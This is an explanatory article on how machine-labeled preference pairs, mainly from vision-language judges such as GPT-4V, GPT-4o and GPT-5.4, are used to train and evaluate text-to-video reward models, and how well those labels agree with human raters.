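# Machine-labeled preference data for training video reward models

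## What is a machine-labeled preference, and how does it train a reward model?

A video reward model is a neural network that takes a text prompt and a video clip and returns a score, which should be higher for clips that people would rate as better renderings of the prompt. Developers use these scores to compare text-to-video generators (models that produce a video from a text prompt, sometimes with a first frame) and to train a generator further toward clips that people like. A reward model learns to score from preference pairs, each of which contains two clips for the same prompt and a label that marks one clip as better or marks a tie. A person can label the pair after watching both clips. If software labels it instead, the result is a machine-labeled preference. The training step is the same in both cases, so the reward model learns whatever patterns the labels contain.

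### One pair, from prompt to training step

Suppose the prompt is "a dog catches a frisbee on a beach", and two different generators produce clips A and B from it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, made their pairs this way and hired professional annotators to record "A wins", "tie" or "B wins" separately for visual quality, motion quality and how well the clip matches the prompt. Three annotators judged each pair, and a reviewer settled disagreements.

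The reward model then scores each clip on its own. Say A gets 1.2, B gets 0.4, and the label marks A as better. The usual way to turn this into a training signal goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons. Their model puts the probability that A beats B at sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeled outcome:

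loss = −log sigmoid(r(better) − r(worse))

When A's score is 0.8 higher than B's, the model gives the label "A is better" a probability of 0.69, and the loss is about 0.37. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower that loss, which raises A's score relative to B's. If the labeler had marked B instead, the labeled outcome would have a probability of 0.31 and the loss would be about 1.17. The strength of the push on the score gap equals one minus the probability of the labeled outcome, so it is 0.31 for the right label and 0.69 for the wrong one. The wrong label therefore pushes more than twice as hard as the right one on this pair, which the model already ranks correctly. The damage over a whole dataset depends on whether the wrong labels are biased in one direction.

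The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would produce the same loss. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, warns against reading a raw reward score as an absolute measure of quality. The formula also assumes that a clip's quality doesn't depend on the clip it is compared with. As *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) points out for images, this assumption allows a model trained on comparisons to score a single item on its own.

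Developers could instead train the network to reproduce ratings on a five-point scale, without comparing clips. Liu and colleagues tried both methods, using labels from the same annotators. The Bradley-Terry version did better at every training set size, which they explain by noting that annotators can often tell apart two clips that they would rate the same. The advantage was modest on their test benchmark, where the Bradley-Terry version predicted 72.6% of overall preferences correctly and the rating version predicted 70.2%.

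The plain loss has no term for ties, so training discards the tied pairs. Liu and colleagues extended it to three outcomes, adding a constant, which they set at 5, that controls how much probability goes to a tie. For the scores 1.2 and 0.4, this gives a probability of 31% that A wins, 8% that B wins and 61% that they tie. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses the same loss and constant. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) keep only the ties between two passing clips. Their annotators mark single clips as pass or fail, and two failing clips may be bad to very different degrees, so calling them tied teaches the model something false. This hardly changed accuracy on pairs (78.3%, against 77.8% with all ties and 77.6% with none). But a generator trained against the resulting reward model scored 0.900 for human fidelity on VBench-2.0, a benchmark suite that scores generated video separately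 on many dimensions, compared with about 0.87 with either of the other losses. Reward models with similar accuracy on pairs can evidently differ in how well they train a generator.

### Training a generator on the pairs directly

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses the same pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from two copies of the generator and freezes one of them. The procedure adds random noise to both clips of a pair, and each copy predicts what it would take to undo the noise. Write g for the trainable copy's prediction error on a clip minus the frozen copy's error on the same clip. The loss is then

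−log sigmoid(−(β/2) × (g(better) − g(worse)))

where β controls how far the trainable copy may drift from the frozen one. The loss falls when the trainable copy improves on the better clip more than on the worse one. It is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with the generator's own errors in the place of reward scores. Because the label enters so directly, a researcher can train one generator twice on the same clips with two sets of labels and compare the videos that come out, and several studies test machine labels that way.

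Liu and colleagues used a kind of machine label in their DPO experiments. They trained a reward model, VideoReward, on human preferences, relabeled their training pairs with it, and used those labels for DPO. They also used VideoReward to evaluate the results. With a constant β, it scored the trained generator's clips above the original's on all three dimensions. With a β that shrank at high noise levels, it scored the new clips higher for motion in 91% of cases but for text alignment in only 28%, and the researchers report visible artifacts. Because a generator can improve on part of a score while its videos get worse, they also ran a human evaluation.

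### Where a machine's label comes from

One source of machine-labeled preferences is a judge, a general vision-language model that a developer prompts to score or compare clips without training it as a video reward model. A vision-language model takes in images or video along with text and answers in text. *From Scores to Samples* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare the clips of two generators over 20 prompts. The size of GPT-5.5's preference correlated at 0.595 with the average preference of 42 human raters. This correlation is loose, and with 20 prompts its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. The paper used these verdicts only for evaluation, but such verdicts can also serve as training labels. An older OpenAI model, GPT-4V, supplied 135,000 of them for one reward model.

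An automatic metric is a fixed computation or a small scoring network that assigns a number to a clip. For example, CLIP score measures how close the prompt and the frames are in the shared representation of CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. To label a pair, the developer computes the score for both clips and marks the higher-scoring one as better. This takes very little compute, but the labels may be nearly useless. *VideoScore* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found a rank correlation of about zero between CLIP score and human ratings of text alignment.

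A developer can also construct the pair so that its label is known in advance. *IsoVRBench* (2026) changes one property of a generated video, such as the order of its frames, and holds the rest fixed. The unaltered video is then the better one by construction. The dataset contains 8,000 such pairs covering eight kinds of change.

### The human alternative

VideoReward shows how much work it takes to label preferences with people. Liu and colleagues collected 16,000 prompts and ran them through 12 generators, which produced 108,000 clips. They paired these into 182,000 labeled examples and held back 13,000 for validation. With three annotators per example, people had to view pairs more than half a million times before any review.

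To train VideoScore, He and colleagues had 20 raters grade 33,600 generated clips on five aspects over about four weeks, with roughly one rater per clip. They added 4,000 real videos and gave them all the top grade, so even this human dataset contains some labels assigned by rule rather than by a rater. In *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) broke quality down into 64 yes-or-no questions and gathered 2 million answers on 33,000 videos. They then needed only 1,795 human-labeled pairs to work out how much weight to give each answer.

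Human labels also become outdated. VideoScore was trained on short, low-resolution clips from early generators. It picks the human favorite 71.7% of the time on GenAI-Bench, a test set made up mostly of similar clips, but only 50.2% of the time on newer clips, which is no better than chance. A team that relies on people has to pay for new labels as generators improve, and this recurring cost makes machine labels attractive as much as the initial cost does.

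The newer clips belong to *VideoGen-RewardBench*, which Liu and colleagues built from 420 prompts and 12 recent generators. It has 26,457 human-labeled pairs. VideoReward leads with 73.6% on overall preference, compared with 67.6% for VisionReward. The same team wrote the annotation guidelines for the benchmark and for VideoReward's training data, which probably helps VideoReward. On GenAI-Bench, where it has no such advantage, the three models are within about a percentage point of each other.

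### Checking labels against people

The basic measure is agreement, the share of pairs on which a labeler picks the same clip as human raters. When ties are left out, a random labeler gets 50%.

Ties make accuracy harder to interpret. The ties-included figure on *VideoGen-RewardBench* comes from a procedure that treats every score gap below some threshold as a tie, tries all thresholds, and keeps the one with the best three-way accuracy. Liu and colleagues ran random numbers through it and got 59.1% for motion quality, presumably because about that share of the motion labels are ties, and a high enough threshold gets them all right by calling every pair a tie. VisionReward's 59.0% on the same measure is therefore no better than chance, even though it is above 50%. With ties left out, VisionReward gets 61.0% and random scores get 49.6%. This suggests that it has some ability to rank motion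 quality, but on this test it shows no ability to distinguish ties from wins.

Smaller choices, such as how to count ties, also change the measured agreement. In *WorldMark* (2026), a benchmark for interactive video models, automatic metrics match 85.1% of the preferences that forty annotators expressed, or 87.0% if a human tie counts as agreement. Xu and colleagues dropped "tie" answers from one of their two accuracy measures because GPT-4o and Gemini gave them so often. That measure covers only the pairs for which the model picked a winner, so it doesn't show how the model would have labeled the rest.

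People often disagree with each other too, so 100% agreement is the wrong target. *MSBench* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for videos with several shots, reports that one annotator's choice matches another's in 77.0% of cases where neither chose a tie. The benchmark's automatic score picks the preferred video in 67.1% of judgments. That is 17.1 points above 50%, a little under two thirds of the 27.0-point margin for a second annotator. The human figure comes from only 74 comparisons, so it could easily be off by several points.

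Raw agreement also depends on how many answers are available and how common each one is. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who agree on 70% of two-way choices, with both answers equally common, have a kappa of (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.4. At the high end, *VideoJudge* (2025) reports 94.8% agreement and a kappa of 0.895 between two annotators. They were choosing between written answers about videos, and it is easier to agree on those than on which of two clips looks better.

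Correcting for chance can greatly lower measured agreement. In one of He and colleagues' trial rounds, raters gave matching grades for visual quality 78.7% of the time, but Fleiss's kappa, the version for more than two raters, was 0.088. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 77% agreement, because nearly all the clips must have received the same grade. For factual consistency, kappa was slightly negative. He and colleagues judged the overall agreement sufficient to go ahead, while Lian and colleagues cite the same round as evidence that graded scales are unreliable.

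Lian and colleagues had five annotators label clips in two ways. Raw agreement was 54.7% when they compared pairs and 77.3% when they passed or failed single clips. The gap is smaller after correcting for chance, with kappas of 0.35 and 0.49, because chance agreement is about 30% for comparisons and about 55% for pass-or-fail, which has only two answers. Lian and colleagues prefer labeling single clips, but the advantage doesn't extend to finer scales. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgment, found that annotators agreed more when comparing pairs than when rating items from 1 to 5. In that study, how often annotators declared a tie ranged from never to 25.7% of the time, and those who declared ties more often agreed less with the group.

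Kappa doesn't measure the direction of errors. Two labelers that each agree with people on 70% of balanced pairs both get a kappa of 0.4, even if one errs at random and the other errs only by choosing the clip with less movement. A reward model would learn quite different things from them.

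## How did GPT-4V label 135,000 preferences, and what did a reward model learn from them?

In *Boosting Text-to-Video Generative Model with MLLMs Feedback*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4V grade about 54,000 clips, turned the grades into a dataset of 135,000 preferences called VideoPrefer, and used it to train a reward model called VideoRM. The paper is a useful example because it follows the labels from GPT-4V's grades to a tuned generator, but its setup is now dated. GPT-4V could take in at most ten frames of a video, and most of the clips came from generators that produced about two seconds of footage. Human-labeled datasets of the time covered similar clips, which is partly why Liu and colleagues collected new labels.

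### From grades to pairs

Wu and colleagues drew 12,900 prompts at random from VidProM, a collection of 1.67 million text-to-video prompts, and added about a thousand captions from ActivityNet and MSR-VTT, two collections of real footage. They collected four clips for each of the roughly 14,000 prompts. For a VidProM prompt, generators picked at random from a pool of eight produced all four clips. For a caption, generators produced three, and the fourth was the real footage that the caption describes. They expect the real footage to help a reward model generalize, but they didn't test this, and it makes up less than 2% of the clips.

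GPT-4V then graded the clips one at a time, from sampled frames. It gave each clip a grade from 1 to 5 for how well it followed the prompt and another for its quality, with a short written reason for each. In the instructions for prompt-following, a 1 means "Irrelevant: No alignment" and a 5 means "Fully aligns, meets all requirements". The quality grade combines several criteria. A 1 describes clips that are "blurry, underexposed with significant noise", and a 5 requires clarity, rich colors and good composition as well as "perfect temporal consistency and excellent dynamics".

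The decision to grade clips separately had a precedent. In *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wu, Huang and Wei (2024) had GPT-4V judge 1,500 samples from two human-labeled image datasets, in one condition by scoring each image and in the other by ranking two images directly. On both datasets, its scores matched human choices more often than its rankings did. The VideoPrefer paper doesn't make this comparison for video.

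An example from VideoPrefer shows how the grades become preferences. The prompt describes a man typing on a portable computer while a cat watches him, and GPT-4V graded the four clips for it as follows.

| Clip | What GPT-4V noted | Prompt-following | Quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No obvious artifacts, but man and cat almost motionless | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| B | Only the man's hand in view, but rich detail and tapping movements | 4 | 4 | 4 |
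| C | Man types, but the laptop deforms and objects disappear | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| D | Rich detail, but weak movement | 5 | 3 | 4 |

To train VideoRM, Wu and colleagues averaged each clip's two grades and compared the averages. Four clips form six pairs. Here A, B and D each beat C, which gives three preference pairs, and the other three pairs are ties that drop out of training. A clip that wins by half a point gets the same label as one that wins by three points.

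Averaging also loses some information. GPT-4V graded A above B for following the prompt and B above A for quality, but the two preferences average to a tie, so VideoRM isn't trained on either.

All three remaining labels depend on C's low quality grade. If GPT-4V had given C a 4 for quality, every clip would have averaged 4 and the prompt would have produced no pairs. In general, each clip appears in three pairs, so one mistaken grade can produce up to three wrong labels. A dataset built this way contains fewer independent judgments than its size suggests.

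The quality instructions may also favor clips with little movement. They mention movement only in the descriptions of grades 4 and 5, while inconsistent subjects and backgrounds can lower a clip's grade to 2 or 1. The nearly motionless clip A therefore got a higher quality grade than clip C, in which the man types but objects vanish. Many people would probably agree with GPT-4V, but over thousands of clips the same instructions could produce motion bias, a tendency to prefer clean, nearly still clips to moving clips with visible faults.

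The total of 135,000 makes sense only if it counts preferences for prompt-following and quality separately, which allows up to 168,000. With averaged grades, 14,000 prompts can produce at most 84,000 pairs, and fewer once ties are removed. Counted separately, the example above yields nine preferences, four for prompt-following and five for quality, and nine per prompt would come to 126,000. VideoRM must have trained on fewer than 135,000 pairs.

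The description of the training contains another inconsistency. Wu and colleagues write that they averaged "all 16 aspects" of each clip, but GPT-4V graded only two. VBench, the predecessor of VBench-2.0, has 16 dimensions and was one of their test sets, so the number probably comes from there.

### How well did GPT-4V match human raters?

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4V on part of TVGE, a dataset that Wu, Fang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Towards A Better Metric for Text-to-Video Generation*. TVGE contains 2,543 clips from five generators, and ten trained raters graded each clip for text alignment and for quality. Wu and colleagues chose GPT-4V as the labeler because its accuracy on text alignment was 69.65%, compared with 64.71% for Google's Gemini Pro Vision and 53.20% for the open model LLaVA 1.6-34B.

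Wu and colleagues also report a Spearman correlation of 0.486 between GPT-4V and the human ratings. This measures how similarly two lists rank the same items, from 0 for unrelated rankings to 1 for identical ones. The value probably doesn't test VideoPrefer's grading method, because the earlier TVGE paper contains the same value for GPT-4V from a different procedure. There, GPT-3.5 turned each prompt into multiple-choice questions, GPT-4V answered them about the clip using traced motion paths, and the share of correct answers became the clip's score. The correlations for four other models also match the TVGE paper's to three decimals. The 69.65% accuracy doesn't appear in the TVGE paper's results and may be a new measurement, but Wu and colleagues don't explain how they formed the pairs or handled ties.

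The check also covers only text alignment, one of the two dimensions GPT-4V graded. TVGE has human ratings for quality too, but the VideoPrefer paper doesn't report how well GPT-4V agrees with them. Accuracy on text alignment is weak evidence of accuracy on quality, because the two kinds of rating are only loosely related. Wu, Fang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.223 between them and concluded that the dimensions should be considered independently. VideoRM's training data, however, merges them with equal weight.

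### Is 69.65% as good as a person?

Wu and colleagues call GPT-4V a reliable annotator because its accuracy is very close to the rate at which qualified human annotators agree with each other, which they put at about 70%. None of the four papers they cite for that rate is about video. Three are about written answers, and the fourth is the earlier image study. Wu, Huang and Wei give human agreement as 65.3% on one image dataset and 78.1% on another, so the rate varies a lot even within one medium.

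*UltraFeedback* (2023), one of the text papers, doesn't support the comparison very well. For its dataset of written answers graded by GPT-4, three annotators compared 400 pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with individual annotators 59.7% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. The figure near 70% is GPT-4's 68.6% agreement with the majority vote of the three, which is easier to match than one person's opinion because some individual quirks cancel out. On TVGE, GPT-4V's answers were probably compared with the average of the ten raters, which would have given it the same advantage.

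The two agreement rates are also on different scales. The *UltraFeedback* annotators could choose a tie, so chance agreement is 33% if all three answers are equally common, and GPT-4's 68.6% agreement with the majority becomes a kappa of about 0.53. GPT-4V's 69.65% on TVGE becomes about 0.39, assuming that ties are left out and chance is 50%. On these assumptions, GPT-4V did noticeably worse on video than GPT-4 did on text, even though the two percentages are only a point apart.

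In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), another of the four cited papers, simulated annotators agreed well with people on text but still favored the first answer in the prompt and answers from the model they were built on. In VideoPrefer, GPT-4V saw one clip at a time, so it couldn't favor whichever came first. Other biases, such as a preference for still clips, could remain without lowering its accuracy on text alignment.

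TVGE has ten ratings per clip, so Wu and colleagues could have made a better comparison by testing how often one rater's choice matched the average of the other nine on the pairs GPT-4V labeled. Without that number, 69.65% shows that GPT-4V's grades contain useful information about text alignment, but not that they are as good as a person's. *MantisScore* (2024), the first version of the VideoScore paper, however, reports that methods that prompt vision-language models correlate poorly with human ratings.

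### Frames and temperature

Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4V's accuracy with four, six, eight and ten frames per clip. Accuracy rose up to eight frames and then fell at ten, the most GPT-4V could process. They suggest that more frames give a fuller picture of the clip until the input gets too long for the model to use well. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, and the best number of frames may be different for another judge or for longer clips.

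Eight evenly spaced frames from a two-second clip are about a quarter of a second apart, so the judge cannot see a flicker or a jump that begins and ends between two of them. Such faults are among the main things that separate video quality from image quality, and the judge may miss them however well it understands each frame. Later researchers have also had judges compare short segments of the clips.

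The second test varied temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Of the four values tested, from 0.3 to 0.9, lower ones gave more accurate labels. Wu, Huang and Wei had seen the same with images, where a higher temperature also made GPT-4V less likely to repeat its answer to the same question. Some of a judge's errors are therefore random, and a developer can reduce them by lowering the temperature, though this doesn't help with mistakes the judge makes every time.

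### What VideoRM adds to an image model

VideoRM starts from HPS v2, an image reward model that other researchers made by fine-tuning CLIP on human choices between images. The dataset behind HPS v2 has 798,000 such choices. Even the version of VideoRM trained only on machine-labeled videos therefore gets its initial ability to judge images from human preferences, not from GPT-4V.

A developer can score a video with HPS v2 by averaging the scores of its frames. Shuffling the frames wouldn't change the average, so it contains no information about movement. Wu and colleagues added two components to fix this. The first, called temporal shift, passes part of each frame's features to neighboring frames between layers of the image encoder and has no weights of its own. The second, a temporal transformer, is a small network that takes the features of eight frames in order and combines them into a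 representation of the whole clip.

The Bradley-Terry loss on the preference pairs updates only the temporal transformer. The text encoder and image layers of HPS v2 stay frozen, so GPT-4V's labels can change how VideoRM combines frames and what it takes from them, but not the frame features that HPS v2 computes.

Wu and colleagues trained three versions of the reward model. VideoRM-V used only GPT-4V's labels, VideoRM-H used only existing human-labeled datasets, and the final VideoRM used both. The table gives the percentage of human preferences that each version predicted correctly on three test sets, along with the results for two image reward models not trained on video preferences.

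| Reward model | Video labels in training | TVGE | VBench | T2VQA-DB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2 | None | 69.5 | 55.7 | 52.8 | 59.3 |
| PickScore | None | 64.7 | 53.9 | 61.2 | 59.9 |
| VideoRM-H | Human | 72.8 | 60.2 | 64.3 | 65.8 |
| VideoRM-V | GPT-4V | 73.0 | 61.1 | 65.1 | 66.4 |
| VideoRM | Both | 73.7 | 63.5 | 65.4 | 67.5 |

VideoRM-V did slightly better than VideoRM-H, the human-labeled version, on all three test sets. This is more impressive than the small margin suggests, because only VideoRM-H trained on other samples from the same three datasets, which one might expect to give it a clear advantage.

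The result still doesn't show that a GPT-4V label is as good as a human one. Wu and colleagues count 91,500 preferences in the three human-labeled datasets combined, before test samples are removed, covering about 2,500 prompts. VideoPrefer has 135,000 preferences and 14,000 prompts. VideoRM-V may have done well because it was trained on a greater variety of prompts and clips, even if its individual labels were worse. To separate the effects of label quality and dataset size, someone would have to train two reward models on the same clips, one with human labels and one with GPT-4V's.

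The 0.6-point difference in the averages is also too small to support a strong conclusion. Wu and colleagues trained each model once and reported no error bars. On the 2,300-sample T2VQA-DB test set, sampling error alone is about one percentage point, which is more than the 0.8-point difference between the two versions. The safest conclusion is that a larger set of machine labels trained a reward model about as well as a smaller set of human labels.

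Design choices mattered more than the source of the labels. The average was 67.7% when Wu and colleagues started from PickScore instead of HPS v2, and 66.7% when they started from ImageReward, another image reward model. That one-point difference is larger than the gap between human and GPT-4V labels. Replacing the temporal transformer with a simple convolution layer lowered the average from 67.5% to 63.3%.

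The gain over the starting model, HPS v2, also varies by test set. On TVGE, averaging HPS v2's frame scores already gives 69.5%, and training on GPT-4V's labels added only 3.5 points. On T2VQA-DB, training added 12.3 points, from barely above chance to 65.1%. Some of that gain may reflect a weakness of HPS v2 rather than anything specific to video, since PickScore reaches 61.2% there with frame scores alone.

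GPT-4V's labels still contributed something, however. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues trained VideoRM on growing portions of VideoPrefer, and its accuracy rose with the amount of data. The image study adds evidence that the choice of labeler matters. Wu, Huang and Wei collected similar amounts of labels from GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and LLaVA and trained a reward model on each set. The reward model trained on GPT-4V's labels was the most accurate, followed by the one trained on Gemini's. The labelers ranked in the same order for agreement with people.

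Adding human labels to GPT-4V's raised average accuracy from 66.4% to 67.5%, with most of the increase coming from a 2.4-point gain on VBench. The human labels may have corrected some of GPT-4V's mistakes. But the mixture also had more data than VideoRM-V and included training samples from VBench, and either could explain the gain.

### A student better than its teacher?

VideoRM-V predicts human preferences on TVGE with 73.0% accuracy, compared with 69.65% for GPT-4V, which labeled its training data. A reward model can in principle be more accurate than its labeler. If GPT-4V labels many similar pairs and gets 70% of them right, with its mistakes scattered at random, the reward model can learn the pattern in the majority and apply it more consistently than GPT-4V did. This works only when the mistakes are random, because the reward model also learns consistent ones.

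These numbers are a poor test of the idea because they measure different things. GPT-4V's accuracy is for text alignment on a subset of TVGE, while VideoRM-V predicted the average of the alignment and quality ratings on a test set that Wu and colleagues drew separately. The size of that test set is also unclear. They report 15,000 samples, but TVGE has about five clips for each of 500 prompts, which is enough for only about 5,000 pairs.

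HPS v2 scores 69.5% on VideoRM-V's test without any labels from GPT-4V, so the student started out roughly level with its teacher's reported accuracy. This offers a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap. Running GPT-4V on the same test pairs would show whether the student really surpassed it.

### Did people prefer the resulting videos?

Wu and colleagues first tested VideoRM on choosing among finished clips. They generated 32 clips for each of 200 prompts and took the three that each reward model scored highest. Five annotators then compared the selections and could declare a tie. VideoRM's win rate averaged 72% against CLIP, 67% against ImageReward, 65% against HPS v2 and 62% against PickScore. All the clips came from one generator, ModelScopeT2V, so VideoRM couldn't win by favoring clips from a better generator.

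Wu and colleagues then used VideoRM to tune ModelScopeT2V for 400 training steps, with a method they called DRaFT-V. The generator produces a clip, VideoRM scores it, and the training procedure calculates which small changes to the generator's weights would raise the score. To save computation, it traces the effect of those changes through only the last ten steps of turning noise into a clip.

In the human study, five annotators compared clips from the tuned and untuned generators on 100 prompts. They preferred the generator tuned with VideoRM to both the original and one tuned by the same method with HPS v2 as the reward model. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with InstructVideo, an earlier tuning method, and VideoRM again did better than HPS v2. Both comparisons with HPS v2 changed only the reward model, so they are good evidence that VideoRM is the better reward model for tuning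 this generator.

It is harder to tell how much GPT-4V's labels contributed, because the study used VideoRM, which was also trained on human labels, and Wu and colleagues report no generator tuned with VideoRM-V or VideoRM-H alone. The tuning prompts came partly from the same three datasets as the prompts in the human study, so some may have appeared in both. Other reward models' scores also rose during tuning, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign of real improvement, but one of those models, HPS v2, is not an independent check because VideoRM contains its frozen layers.

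The annotators gave only an overall preference, so we can't tell from their answers whether tuning improved the movement in the generator's videos or only the look of individual frames. Wu and colleagues write that VideoRM selects clips with "more dynamic content" and support this with example frames. They did not measure movement before and after tuning, which would have shown whether the generator had learned any preference for still clips in GPT-4V's grades.

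## How often do proprietary judges agree with human raters?

GPT-4V's 69.65% agreement on TVGE covered only text alignment. *SAFESORA* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared a later OpenAI model, GPT-4o, with people on a wider range of judgments. Its dataset has 51,691 human preferences between generated clips. Crowdworkers first compared two clips on instruction following, correctness, informativeness and aesthetics, then chose the more helpful one overall. Separately, they marked which of 12 kinds of harm, such as violence or animal abuse, applied to each clip, and chose the safer one.

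Dai and colleagues gave GPT-4o frames from both clips and compared its answers with the crowdworkers'. Agreement was low on the overall preference and on the four narrower ones, and it fell toward 50% as they added frames. Agreement was lower for judgments that depend on time, such as informativeness, which favors clips whose objects move and interact over clips that only pan across a static scene. GPT-4o did agree well with the crowdworkers on the harm labels.

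GPT-4o could take at most ten images, or five per clip. Using more frames lowered its agreement with human raters, which is odd because GPT-4V's accuracy had improved with more frames, up to eight, when it graded one clip at a time. GPT-4o may have mixed up frames from the two clips, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### Why harm is easier to recognize than quality

Dai and colleagues suggest that a single frame is enough to decide most harm labels. If a clip contains a gory scene, almost any sample of frames will include some of it. But the faults that make one clip worse than another may appear only in the change from one frame to the next.

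The two tasks also require different judgments. A harm label depends on what a clip contains, which GPT-4o is good at recognizing. Two clips for the same prompt usually contain much the same things, so the judge has to rank them by smaller differences, such as a hand with a missing finger or a walk that looks wrong.

Part of the gap may come from how common each answer is. The crowdworkers gave no harm label to 76.29% of the clips, so a labeler that called every clip safe would agree with them that often on whether a clip is harmful. Always answering "no" for a single category, such as animal abuse, would produce even higher agreement. Correcting for chance with Cohen's kappa would probably narrow the gap. Dai and colleagues concluded that general models could not yet replace people for labeling preferences, which was reasonable for a judge that saw five frames per clip.

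### GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash in 2025

In *MJ-VIDEO*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested proprietary judges on a new benchmark, MJ-Bench-Video. It has 5,421 human-labeled pairs, including 1,496 from SafeSora, and they set aside 1,085 of the 5,421 for testing. They prompted the judges to rate one clip at a time, without analyzing it first, on a scale of ten phrases from "Extremely Poor" to "Outstanding". The clip with the higher rating counted as the judge's choice.

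Judges often gave both clips the same rating, so Tong and colleagues report two scores. The strict score counts a tie as wrong, and the tie-aware score gives it half credit. The tie rate is twice the difference between the two scores. On overall preference, GPT-4o scored 35.35% and 54.6%, so it tied about 38% of the pairs and was right on about 57% of the rest. Gemini scored 2.66% and 48.67%. It tied about 92% of the pairs, and a developer using it to label training data this way would have to discard them.

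These figures need some caution. GPT-4o and Gemini have identical scores on a second test set, drawn from SafeSora, which looks like a copying error. The overall test also seems to be much smaller than 1,085 pairs, because the strict scores of seven other models all correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 118. With about a hundred pairs, GPT-4o's 54.6% is only about one standard error above chance. The GenAI-Bench results don't have the copying problem. On that benchmark, GPT-4o scored about 21% of pairs as ties and was right on about 62% of the rest, while Gemini scored 59% as ties and was right on about 52% of the rest.

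The scores for GPT-4o on separate aspects are as follows, with the tie rate worked out from the two scores.

| Aspect | Strict score | Tie-aware score | Pairs tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the prompt | 50.0% | 62.8% | 26% |
| Safety | 50.0% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Fineness (sharpness, distortion) | 27.3% | 42.2% | 30% |
| Coherence and consistency | 40.0% | 59.2% | 38% |
| Bias and fairness | 33.3% | 66.7% | 67% |

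On safety and bias, GPT-4o always either picked the right clip or gave a tie. This fits the SafeSora result, but the scores on these two aspects are mostly simple fractions such as 1/6 and 5/13, so they may be based on only about a dozen pairs or fewer. GPT-4o did worse than chance only on fineness.

Tong and colleagues also had the judges rate single clips as good or bad on each aspect, and the results help explain why Gemini tied so often. Both judges agreed with the annotators on about 83% of clips for safety. For coherence, GPT-4o agreed on 45% and Gemini on only 5%, which means Gemini gave the opposite rating on nearly every clip. The annotators probably found almost all the clips coherent, while Gemini rated almost all of them poor. A judge can rate clips too low and still rank them correctly, but if it uses only the bottom of the scale, it has few ratings to tell two clips apart.

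### Newer judges in 2026

*WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on WorldRewardBench, a much larger set of 5,969 pairs. Each video generator gets a first frame and a question about what happens next, such as when a person quickly pulls a tablecloth away. Fifteen trained annotators rated the clips from 1 to 5 for reasoning, temporal consistency and aesthetics. The researchers weighted these ratings 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, added them up, and derived the pairs from the totals, treating a gap below 0.1 as a tie.

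The judges compared two clips directly and could declare a tie. GPT-5.4 received eight frames of each clip, Gemini 3.1 Flash received one frame per second, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, received about ten frames. The table gives their agreement with the human preferences.

| Type of case | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Flash | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 67.8% | 60.4% | 76.2% |
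| Human behavior | 76.8% | 66.3% | 77.5% |
| Logic, mathematics and science | 78.4% | 67.7% | 77.1% |
| Text, charts and other information | 63.7% | 58.1% | 61.8% |
| All, without ties | 71.4% | 63.0% | 74.4% |
| All, with ties | 63.0% | 54.4% | 67.1% |

The open model did better overall than both proprietary ones, so a proprietary judge doesn't necessarily give better labels. GPT-5.4's lead over Gemini is harder to interpret because the two models were given different frames. All three did worst on clips with text, charts or data, where a single wrong digit can make an otherwise good clip fail.

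With ties included, GPT-5.4's agreement with human raters was 63.0% when it compared clips directly and 53.4% when it scored them one at a time. GPT-4V had shown the opposite pattern on images, doing better with separate scores. Gemini 3.1 Flash also did slightly better with separate scores, by two points at most. The better method evidently depends on the judge, so a developer would have to test both on each one.

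Wu, Cui and colleagues also found a systematic error, which more pairs would not average out. In a ranking based on the human preferences, the generator Seedance 2.0 came first, and the 8-second and 12-second versions of Sora 2 came fifth and sixth. Their pairwise judge ranked the two Sora 2 versions first and second. It received eight frames per clip whatever the length, so the frames of a longer clip were further apart and covered more events. The researchers think the judge scored the extra events as better reasoning and failed to detect the smoother, more realistic motion that people liked in Seedance's clips. A reward model trained on such labels could learn to favor longer clips.

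Two other tests used Gemini 3.1 Pro. *VA-Judger* (Huang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) studied clips with sound. Its rubric requires scores from 1 to 10 on five dimensions and then a winner, with no ties. In a pilot study of 200 pairs with clear differences in quality, Gemini agreed with human annotators on 80%. On 200 hard pairs, it agreed on only 60%. If either clip in a pair is equally likely to win, kappa is 0.6 for the clear pairs and 0.2 for the hard ones, so agreement beyond chance was about two thirds lower on the hard pairs.

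The highest agreement rate comes from *Loupe* (2026), which describes an agent system that helps video generators with prompts requiring factual knowledge. Five raters compared clips made with and without this help on 300 prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the raters' majority on overall quality for 87.67% of pairs. When it gave two clips the same score, the researchers prompted it with both to pick one.

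| Judge | Test | Pairs | Tie rule | Human label | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | WorldRewardBench | 5,947 | Ties left out | Combined ratings | 71.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | WorldRewardBench | 5,969 | Ties left out | Combined ratings | 63.0% |
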